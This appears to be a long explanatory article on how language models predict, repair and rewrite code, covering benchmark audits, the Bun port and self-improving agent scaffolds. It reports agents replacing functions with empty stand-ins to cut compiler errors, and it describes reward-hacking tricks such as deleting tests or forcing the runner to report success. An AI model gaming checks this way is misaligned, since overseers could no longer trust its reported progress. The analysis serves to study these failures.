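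Recall probably does not explain the whole loss. Le and colleagues also tried misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. If the models relied mainly on what names mean, these should have lowered scores the most. On the contest solutions, however, all four models' scores fell less with misleading names than with look-alike names, and GPT-4o still scored 82.3%. Some of the mistakes may come from mixing up names that are hard to tell apart. People also rely on names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which compares models with human readers, notes that misleading names can lead to confident but wrong interpretations.

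Recall gives the wrong answer if the symbols change their meaning. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language, together with formal rules they had written for it. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of operators, so that + meant subtraction and − meant addition. Another replaced the usual symbols and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script.

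DS-Qwen 32B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, scored 95% on short human-written programs under the normal rules, 77% with the unfamiliar letters, and only 3% with the exchanged symbols. It could follow new rules, but not when they gave familiar symbols different meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro largely avoided this problem on the short programs, scoring 98% with exchanged symbols. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, however, its score dropped from 69% under the normal rules to 39% under the exchanged ones. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping for the best model it covers, at least on short programs.

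The researchers also asked for a trace listing every rule applied and every intermediate state in order. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 35%, on the same kind of short programs for which it nearly always gave the right final values. A correct output is therefore poor evidence that a model can account for each step leading to it.

### Training on records of execution

A program's text rarely shows what its variables contain while it runs. Meta's researchers added this information to the training data of their 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM). They ran more than 120 million Python functions, recording the local variables before each line and then the line itself. The trained model can write the same kind of record for a new function, alternating between variables and lines until it reaches the return value.

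On CRUXEval, these traces led to the right output in 87.7% of cases. Ordinary written reasoning did so in 94.3%, but used 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace. About 97% of the intermediate states recorded in the traces matched the real ones exactly.

Training a model to predict code's output more accurately did not make it better at repairing software. The researchers trained several versions of a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on different mixtures of data. Adding execution traces raised its output prediction score on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs of real faults at repository scale, it scored 18.6% without the traces and 18.4% with them. That score rose to 22.1% when the researchers also added records of agents working on software. The two skills were largely separate in this experiment, though a larger model might make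 more use of the traces.

A model can also predict the output of code it wrote. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), CWM and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B learned both to solve contest problems and to predict what their own solutions would output. The paper reports that they predicted these outputs reliably, in contrast to earlier findings, although models trained only on prediction did better. Here, a model's "own code" means code it has just produced, not the code or weights that run it.

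### What hidden states contain about a program

A model might have information about a program that never appears in its answers. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, searched for it in the hidden states of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, while they worked as agents on real software. The researchers collected 22,714 runs and tested the software after every edit. They wanted to know whether the hidden states revealed four facts about the current version:

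- whether it parses, so that it can run at all;
- whether it passes all the tests;
- whether fewer tests fail than at the start;
- whether a test that used to pass now fails.

The researchers used linear probes. A probe multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in a hidden state by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example that the program passes its tests. The researchers fitted the coefficients on some tasks and measured the probe's AUC on others. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen passing version than to a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

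The best probe for predicting that all tests would pass reached an AUC of 0.83, and the best for predicting fewer failing tests reached 0.84. Hidden states from the middle layers usually gave the best results. Probes for both properties also worked, though less accurately, on a benchmark they were not fitted on. When the researchers shuffled the labels before fitting, the AUC fell to 0.5, so the probes were not simply fitting noise.

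Other probes predicted the state of the program up to 50 steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUC for predicting whether the program would pass all tests fell from about 0.77 to about 0.55 on one benchmark, and from about 0.82 to about 0.65 on the other, as the prediction distance grew to 25 steps. It changed little beyond that. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent programs they have not yet written, and they call the distance over which this works the latent programming horizon.

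The probe's accuracy could have less interesting explanations. Half of all runs had at most two edits, so the program 25 steps later may often be identical to the current one. Hidden states also contain information about the task, and an easy task is more likely to end in success whatever the agent plans. Silva and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe given only the question predicted whether a model would answer correctly. For predictions about the current version, the agent may already have run the tests and read the result. The control with shuffled labels does not rule out any of these explanations. A stricter experiment would apply the probe to several runs on the same task, before each run's next edit, and check whether it predicted which edits would succeed.

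Even a probe that passed this check would not show that the agent uses the information. To test that, researchers would have to change the hidden state along the direction the probe found and see whether the agent's next edit changes accordingly. Silva and colleagues leave this test to future work. A probe is also separate from the model, so its success does not mean that the model could report the same facts about its own activations.

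### Running the code instead

An agent with tools has little reason to simulate 1,002 iterations, because it can run the program and read the result. Programmers also run code to find out what it does, since tracing a run this long by hand would take an afternoon and probably lead to a mistake. One could object that running the program takes no understanding, because the Python interpreter does the work and someone who knew nothing about programming could start the same run. But nobody concludes from this habit that programmers don't understand their work.

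The experiment with CWM's smaller versions supports the programmers' side, because a large gain in prediction made no difference to repair. But running code has limits. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out that tests establish only that two programs agree on the inputs someone tried. Choosing good inputs takes some idea of where a program might fail. Some programs also take too long or are too risky to test by running them, such as a training run that lasts months or a script that deletes files.

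Simulation can also help when the code can be run. *DuET* (2026) describes a system that reads a programming problem and predicts the correct output for a given test input. It can write a solution and run it, but a mistake in the code can produce the wrong output. So the system also has the model simulate pseudocode, an informal outline of the solution, which is less prone to coding mistakes but more prone to simulation errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, combining the two methods gave the correct output in 81.1% of cases, 5.6 percentage points more than a rival method that only ran code.

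Exact prediction is a poor measure of understanding when the main difficulty is a long series of additions. A fairer test would let the agent run the program but make it write down beforehand what it expects and why. Meta's researchers show CWM doing something close to this on a contest problem. It writes a solution, predicts the outputs for a few inputs of its own choosing, and compares its predictions with the actual outputs. When a prediction fails, the agent learns that its account of the program is wrong, which it would not learn from the output alone.

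## Working on large programs

When Meta's model checked its account of a contest program, it had the whole program in its context window. Most commercial software is far too large to fit in one. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes the main codebase of a company that sells data storage and analysis, which has 17 million lines in 63,000 source files, excluding tests. At ten tokens per line, it would fill 170 million-token context windows, so an agent working on it has to choose which small part to read.

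### Finding the right lines

A fault in Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows how an agent can do this by combining its tools for searching, editing and running code. Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. An agent given this report might proceed as follows:

1. Search the code for "username" and "validator", which leads to the file `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`.
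2. Open the file and find the pattern for permitted names, `^[\w.@+-]+$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a text, but also just before a final line break.
3. Write a short program that submits "ada" plus a line break, and confirm that Django accepts it.
4. Replace `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.
5. Run the short program again, then Django's own tests for user accounts. If one fails, read the error message and revise the change.

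The agent has read perhaps a few hundred lines of Django by then. It assumes that nothing in the rest of the code depends on the old behaviour, and it can check this only by searching further and running more tests. Programmers who join a large project work in much the same way.

A search can also miss part of a fault. The file contains two versions of the pattern, one for plain English letters and one for international ones, and an agent that corrected only the first would leave the second faulty. Searching also depends on descriptive names. The models that Le and colleagues tested became worse at reading code when its names were removed, and an agent searching for "validator" will not find one named `check2`.

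Snowflake tested agents on 65 of its own pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers review before merging them into the code. It gave each agent the code from before the change and a description of what to build, then used the tests that had accompanied the real change to decide whether the agent passed. Snowflake's own agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 tasks in at least one of three attempts. This measure is generous because an agent working alone would have to know which attempt had succeeded. Changes within Java code passed in 80% of trials, compared with 55% for changes that spanned Java and C++. The mixed changes may have been harder because the Java and C++ code must handle the data passed between them consistently, or because the changes were larger.

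### What goes wrong

Some requirements are not in the code or the request. For example, a program may need to keep reading files that customers saved ten years ago, though nobody has written this down. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has seen many of these failures and has no commercial reason to exaggerate them.

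In long sessions, agents can also lose information. When the text outgrows the context window, the scaffold replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that compaction can delete the reason an earlier repair failed, so the agent may try it again. An experimental feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, therefore lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next and look up old requirements, failed attempts and test results. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a message meant to steer the work as a new goal and lost track of the original request.

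An agent's report of its own success can also mislead. In one large project, described below, agents had to get a program to compile, or translate into machine code, without errors. Some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. This lowered the error count, so anyone who looked only at that number would have seen progress, even though the program now did less.

Tests catch only some of this. Researchers also use tests to grade coding agents, so weak tests distort the agents' scores as well as their work.

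### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

The best-known test of this kind is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its makers searched the history of 12 open-source Python projects for issues (written reports of a fault or missing feature) and the pull requests that resolved them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how each pair becomes a task. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the pull request, and must change the code without seeing the tests that will grade the change.

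Those tests come in two groups. One group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. In the Django example, such a test would check that Django refuses a username that ends with a line break. The other group passes before and after the real fix, and shows whether the agent broke something else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Some tests rejected correct repairs, and some task descriptions were ambiguous even though the tests accepted only one interpretation. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, developers of leading models routinely reported the models' scores on it.

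### The audits

By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of implementation that the description does not mention | 35.5% |
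| Tests check additional functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, is flawed because its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the task description. An agent that solves the problem correctly but gives its function a different name fails before any test runs. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has a different flaw. The original pull request fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

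The 59.4% applies only to tasks that models often failed, which makes it about 82 of the full set of 500 tasks, or 16%. If solving those tasks required inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already close to that.

Some models had memorized details of the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 could see the solutions and could have revealed parts of them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given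 only the ID of the username task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the new pattern and the line numbers where it belonged.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended replacing it with a newer test, which Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes. Its tasks come from more varied software, including private code from start-ups. The public part uses projects whose licences make AI developers less likely to train on them. Experts rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements, sometimes including the names the tests expect. At first, the best models solved about 23% of the tasks. Eight months later, the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%, which The Decoder's *Anthropic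 releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes to Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI withdrew this recommendation as well, in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. In a separate review, five engineers checked each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the full set. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken.

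Both audits found tests that were too strict, but the second also found many that were too lenient and would pass an incomplete repair. Engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. The top score shows that models could still pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means the model solved about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 were broken, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it, or passed with an incomplete solution.

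OpenAI had a stake in the matter, since its GPT-5.5 had scored only 58.6% on the benchmark it now rejected. But it had rejected SWE-bench Verified on similar grounds when its own models were among the leaders. Both benchmarks took their tests from pull requests. Programmers write such tests to check one particular solution and rarely try to define every acceptable one.

### Harder tests

Newer tests try to measure whether a change is good enough to use. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of one such test, for which more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Grading centers on whether the maintainer would merge the change. The change must do what was asked, and graders also consider its style, the tests it includes and whether it touches anything it should have left alone. It scores zero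 if it violates a condition the maintainer considers essential. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro but 29.3% on FrontierCode. Its tasks are harder and its grading is stricter, so the gap doesn't measure quality alone.

FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter grading than the first version. Six models that had scored between 47% and 55% on the first version scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on the second, so the older test had missed large differences between them. OpenAI has since released two newer models, Astra and Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

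Three other tests cover different kinds of work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on command-line tasks, and InfoQ (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure for it. FrontierSWE v2 tests agentic coding, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for it. MirrorCode comes from Epoch AI and METR, which is known for measuring time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly, as The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* explains.

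| Test | Scores | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5: 45.5%; GPT-6 Astra: 42.8% | Cognition |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra: 57.9% | OpenAI |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2: 69.9%; GPT-6 Astra: 65.5%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 61.2% | Hindustan Times does not say |
| MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.7: 56%; GPT-5.5: 44% | Epoch AI and METR |

Newer models have since overtaken those tested in MirrorCode, but the scores show how far agents could already get without help. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. The researchers estimated that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. No model rebuilt any of the largest programs, although failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The original programs are public, so Epoch AI can't rule out that the models' memory of them helped.

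### Porting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the most detailed account of agents working on a very large program. Jarred Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. He wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to specify when to release each piece of memory. Forgetting to release memory wastes it, and releasing it twice can crash the program. Bun had many of these bugs. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches a large share of them, but Sumner estimated that moving Bun to Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year.

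Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. The agents began on 3 May 2026, and Sumner merged the result 11 days later. At peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The work would have cost around $165,000 at public prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how typical Zig constructions should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and saved their conclusions in a table. With these two documents, an agent could keep its translation of one file consistent with the other files without reading them. After a trial with three files, the agents translated the rest in a fixed cycle in which one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for faults, and a fourth made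 the corrections. The reviewing agents started with fresh context windows and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they noticed that code which had compiled and looked plausible would release a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

At this stage the translated program did not run. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the scaffold divided among the agents. Once the program compiled, the agents turned to Bun's tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 in the first full run to 23 two days later. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they applied to the Rust version unchanged. On one of the six platforms, they included 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks.

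Sumner wrote little of the code, but he supervised closely. He read the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong, he usually changed their instructions instead of editing the code himself. Early on, for example, agents that shared one copy of the code kept undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. He was also the one who noticed the empty stand-in functions. Before merging, he compared much of the Zig and Rust code side by side and made sure the tests were really running.

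The tests still missed 19 faults that users or developers found later. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Zig's `assert(...)` always runs the code inside its brackets, but Rust's `debug_assert!(...)` and the code inside it are left out of the version that users receive. One such check contained a step that the program needed, so the developers' version worked but the users' version failed in some projects. Thimmaiah and colleagues had found the same weakness in a more extreme form when they swapped the meanings of + and −.

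Another fault came from unfinished work. An agent had set a limit to 64 as a placeholder and left a comment that a later phase would supply the right value, but no later phase did. The limit reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that. None of the 1.4 million checks covered this problem.

Sumner works for the company whose model he describes, but outsiders can check some of his claims. He says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code. The models also used Claude Code as their scaffold for the port, so they rewrote a layer of the software that their own scaffold runs on.

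The task suited agents unusually well because the old program defined almost everything the new one should do, and the compiler and tests clearly showed whether each attempt had passed. Few projects start with both advantages. Companies have announced even larger projects, such as an operating system that Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 and more than 1,000 subordinate agents wrote in eight days. It is hard to know how well such a program works without an account of how it was checked that is as full as Sumner's.

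### Working developers

Sumner's comparison with three engineers is an estimate, because nobody ported Bun by hand at the same time. Developers' impressions of how much time AI saves them seem to be unreliable. In a controlled comparison in 2025, METR had sixteen experienced developers work on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

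The models in that trial are long out of date, and METR reported on a follow-up in February 2026. For developers from the first trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR warned that these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some withheld the tasks they thought it would help with most.

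A large gain in coding speed may not lead to much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and take responsibility for the result. These studies measure productivity, so they can't show how well a model understands a program, but they show why a high benchmark score is less useful to an employer than it seems.

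### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting how it is measured, without doing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is the number of tests passed, training reinforces a trick that passes them just as it would a real solution.

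Suppose the only test for the Django repair submits "ada" with a final line break and checks that it is rejected. An agent could add a line that rejects only that text, delete the test, or change the test runner to always report success. Hidden tests, as in SWE-bench, make such cheating harder because the agent can't read or edit them. In everyday work, however, the tests are usually in the same folder as the code.

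The empty functions in the Bun port also satisfied the measure while defeating its purpose. Sumner describes them as a misreading of his instruction to get everything to compile, and it is hard to tell a misreading from a trick by looking at the code. The remedy was the same for either. The agents had begun to justify their workarounds in long comments, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within a few hours.

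A program can also pass its tests legitimately and still be wrong. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 randomly chosen tests will all miss it about 90% of the time. And a correct program doesn't prove that its author understood it, because an agent can arrive at one by trial and error, or from memory, as GPT-5.2 did with the `edit_only` parameter.

Asking for an explanation is more informative than asking for a repair. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 sets of questions about how large programs behave. One question is what a mail server will do if the receiving server never answers: which connection attempts it will make, how long each will last, and what it will write in its log. The agent is allowed to run the software, and normally has to, because reading the code is not enough. Scale Labs reports a 30% pass rate for the top models, though that figure may predate the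 newest ones. The grading is also strict, since an answer must meet every criterion to pass. Still, these questions come closer than any repair to the second and third tests of understanding, explaining behaviour and locating its cause, because a model can't pass them by trying changes until the error message goes away.

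## Agents that rewrite their own scaffold code

The scaffold is the only part of itself that an agent can read from beginning to end. A simple scaffold fits in a single file, so an agent that can fix bugs in Django has the tools to fix its own scaffold. In most experiments with self-modifying agents, the agents try many changes to their scaffolds, and a test score determines which versions to keep.

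### Writing an agent from a specification

In the simplest case, an agent reimplements itself without trying to improve. For *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), Monperrus had a language model write a 926-word specification of a coding agent. It covers the agent's command-line options, its handling of tools, conversations and errors, and the cycle of calling the model and running its tool calls. Monperrus gave the specification to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and asked it to "implement the spec in a single python file". The resulting agent worked without manual corrections. He then gave it the same specification and request, and it wrote a second agent. He checked both programs by hand and found that they met the specification.

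Compiler writers reach a similar milestone when a new language's compiler can compile itself. They write the first version in an older language, then rewrite it in the new one. Monperrus concludes that engineers should maintain and review the specification, since an agent can regenerate the code at any time.

The experiment shows that a current model can write a small scaffold from about two pages of instructions, which earlier and smaller models could not do. But it is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The first agent never had to open its own file, and it would have written a calculator the same way. Most of the skill came from the language model it called. The second agent only had to meet the same requirements as the first, not improve on it, and the two may differ in anything the specification leaves open.

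Reviewing the specification also leaves the model unchecked. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a tampered compiler can insert the same tampering into every compiler it produces, leaving no trace in the source code. Monperrus warns that compromised weights could in the same way compromise every agent the model writes.

### Early self-improvers

An agent that tries to write a better agent needs a way to measure improvement. In 2022 Alex Sheng and Shankar Padmanabhan built a small system in which a code-generating model changed its own source code and kept the changes that improved its performance. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2023, starts with an "improver", a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. STOP also runs the improver on the improver's own code, and rates each new version by the quality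 of the programs it produces.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the tasks in such systems do not always require the skills needed for self-improvement. For example, an improver that gets better at planning delivery routes may not get better at rewriting improvers. The researchers therefore test the agent on repairing software. Changing its own scaffold is the same kind of task, so an agent that scores higher should also be better at improving itself.

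Other researchers had a similar idea at about the same time. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which edits all of its own Python code. After each round of tests, the best agent so far makes the edits for the next round.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs of the original Gödel machine with tests, and keeps unsuccessful versions that may turn out to be useful later. In outline, it works like this:

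```
archive = [base agent]
repeat 80 times:
    parent = draw an agent from the archive
    change = propose one improvement, based on a task the parent failed
    child  = parent makes this change to a copy of its own code
    score  = test the child on coding tasks
    if the child runs and can still edit code:
        add the child and its score to the archive
return the best agent in the archive
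```

The base agent is deliberately simple. It has one tool for running commands and another that can only show or overwrite a whole file.

The draw favours agents that score well and have few working children. Let α be an agent's score, between 0 and 1, and n the number of its children that can edit code. Its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For an archive of three agents, this gives:

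| Agent | Score | Working children | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 20% | 3 | 3% |
| Agent A | 40% | 0 | 71% |
| Agent B | 50% | 4 | 26% |

Agent B scores higher than agent A, but the system is more likely to build on agent A, which has not been built on yet. Even the base agent has a small chance of being chosen.

To decide what the parent should change, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the scaffold's code, the log of a failed task, the parent's attempted repair, and the hidden tests with their results. It then proposes one general improvement, written as an issue like those in SWE-bench, for the parent to implement. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that agents had copied answers from the hidden tests and found none. They chose o1 because it reasoned better than other available models. They see no obstacle in principle to an agent diagnosing itself, but in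 the published runs the agent mainly implemented changes after o1 had located the fault.

Each child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two attempts another 140. A child does not have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents.

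### Gains and ablations

The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The best openly available agent that people had designed, using the same model, scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. The table shows three ablations, with Polyglot scores from a 50-task subset. The last column is the share of child agents on SWE-bench that could still edit code.

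| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Working children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The base agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The second row tests whether better agents are also better at making the next improvement, and the results suggest that they are. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain its lead. The SWE-bench comparison is less fair, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version in the second row, which cost about $10,000.

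Better tools could explain much of the difference. The base agent had to write out a whole file to change one line, which gave it many chances to damage the rest. Once an agent has a tool for replacing a few lines, it will make fewer such mistakes in any program, including its own. It would then be better at improving itself without understanding its scaffold any better.

Even in the full system, nearly half of the edits produced an agent that could not edit code. Breaking a small program that often suggests that the models did not understand it well. But these were 2024 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

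### What the edits changed

Most of the improvements were already familiar from other coding agents. The evolved agents can view part of a file and replace a chosen piece of text. They also make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and have a language model choose the best. The base agent lacked these features only because Zhang and colleagues wanted a simple starting point. A model could therefore suggest them from general knowledge of coding agents, without learning much about this one.

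One change in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent addresses a more specific fault. Agents sometimes finished without changing anything, or changed only test files. The new code checks for this, restores the original files, and tries again with a note in the prompt about what went wrong, for up to three attempts.

The check also doesn't recognize test files in every repository. It treats a file as a test if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, the source of all the first 60 tasks, because they keep their tests in a top-level folder named `tests`. Astropy, an astronomy library that supplies 22 of the other 140 tasks, keeps its tests in folders deeper inside the library. If an agent changed only one of those files, the check would accept it as a real repair. The instructions to o1 had called for improvements that work in any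 repository, but a score on the first 60 tasks could not reveal this failure.

Results with other models are similarly mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the base agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot, with o3-mini solving the test tasks, had a much smaller advantage when switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the base agent, a difference of about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models.

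### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a high score is a good one to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only weak support for it. In a run of the Darwin system on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between an agent's own score and the best score among its descendants was only 0.29, with each agent weighted by the number of tests it had taken. The correlation for SICA was 0.44.

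The paper's own system rates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The rating is the total number of tasks the clade's members have passed, divided by the total they have attempted. Suppose agent A passes 20 of 40 tasks and its descendants pass 15 of 60, so its clade passes 35 of 100. Agent B passes only 16 of 40, but its descendants pass 33 of 60, so its clade passes 49 of 100. The system therefore rates B as the more promising ancestor, even though A has the higher score of its own.

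In the Huxley system's run, the weighted correlation between this measure and the best result among an agent's descendants was 0.78. The calculation left out the branch containing that best result, because the measure would otherwise have partly included the result it was meant to predict. Without the weights, the correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the Darwin system and 0.44 for SICA, so the advantage may be smaller than it appears. It is also unsurprising that some descendants' results predict the others' results better than their ancestor's score does.

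The Huxley system also wastes fewer tests. The Darwin system gives each new agent a whole batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine. The Huxley system decides after every task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It creates an agent only when the number of agents is no larger than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 100 tests it can have about 16 agents, and after 800 about 56. It chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent from the range of plausible success rates for its clade and picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so an agent from it is sometimes picked even if the clade's results so far are poor.

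Both systems started at 40% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 tests each, the Huxley system reached 56.7% and the Darwin system 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. Huxley's lead on a similar Polyglot subset was also about two tasks, and chance could easily account for either lead. The savings in computing time are more convincing, since Huxley used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and Darwin used 1,231. Part of the savings comes from testing and editing different agents in parallel.

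A longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified started with a better agent and raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of the original benchmark. They left out the 93 tasks that the two sets share, so the remaining 207 had played no part in selecting the agent. With GPT-5-mini, it solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people. It beat SWE-agent by a single task, but its gain of about 11 tasks over the starting agent is the kind of evidence the improvement test requires.

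This is self-improvement only in a rather loose sense. In the main SWE-bench comparison, the same scaffold used GPT-5 to write the edits to its code and the weaker GPT-5-mini to solve the test tasks.

### Comparing variants

In all of these systems, an edit starts from one failed attempt at one task. That is thin evidence, because the failure may be due to a defect in the scaffold or to some peculiarity of the task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, left the Huxley system's way of choosing parents in place and gave the editor more to go on. Besides the usual edit from a single failure, their system can make two others:

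- It compares one agent's attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which failed, and looks for a pattern in the agent's behaviour.
- It compares two agents from different lineages on the same task. If one succeeded, the other tries to adopt whatever made the difference. It works from the record of the attempt and does not copy code.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of comparing failures by modeling a scaffold as a list of features, each either right or wrong. If a failed task depends on six features, any of the six may be defective. If a second failed task shares two of those features, and a single defect caused both failures, the defect must be in one of those two. An editor choosing between two features will find the defect more often than one choosing among six. The argument depends on the failures having a common cause, which an editor cannot know beforehand. In their simulations,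 the system lost its advantage when comparing failures did not make a successful repair more likely.

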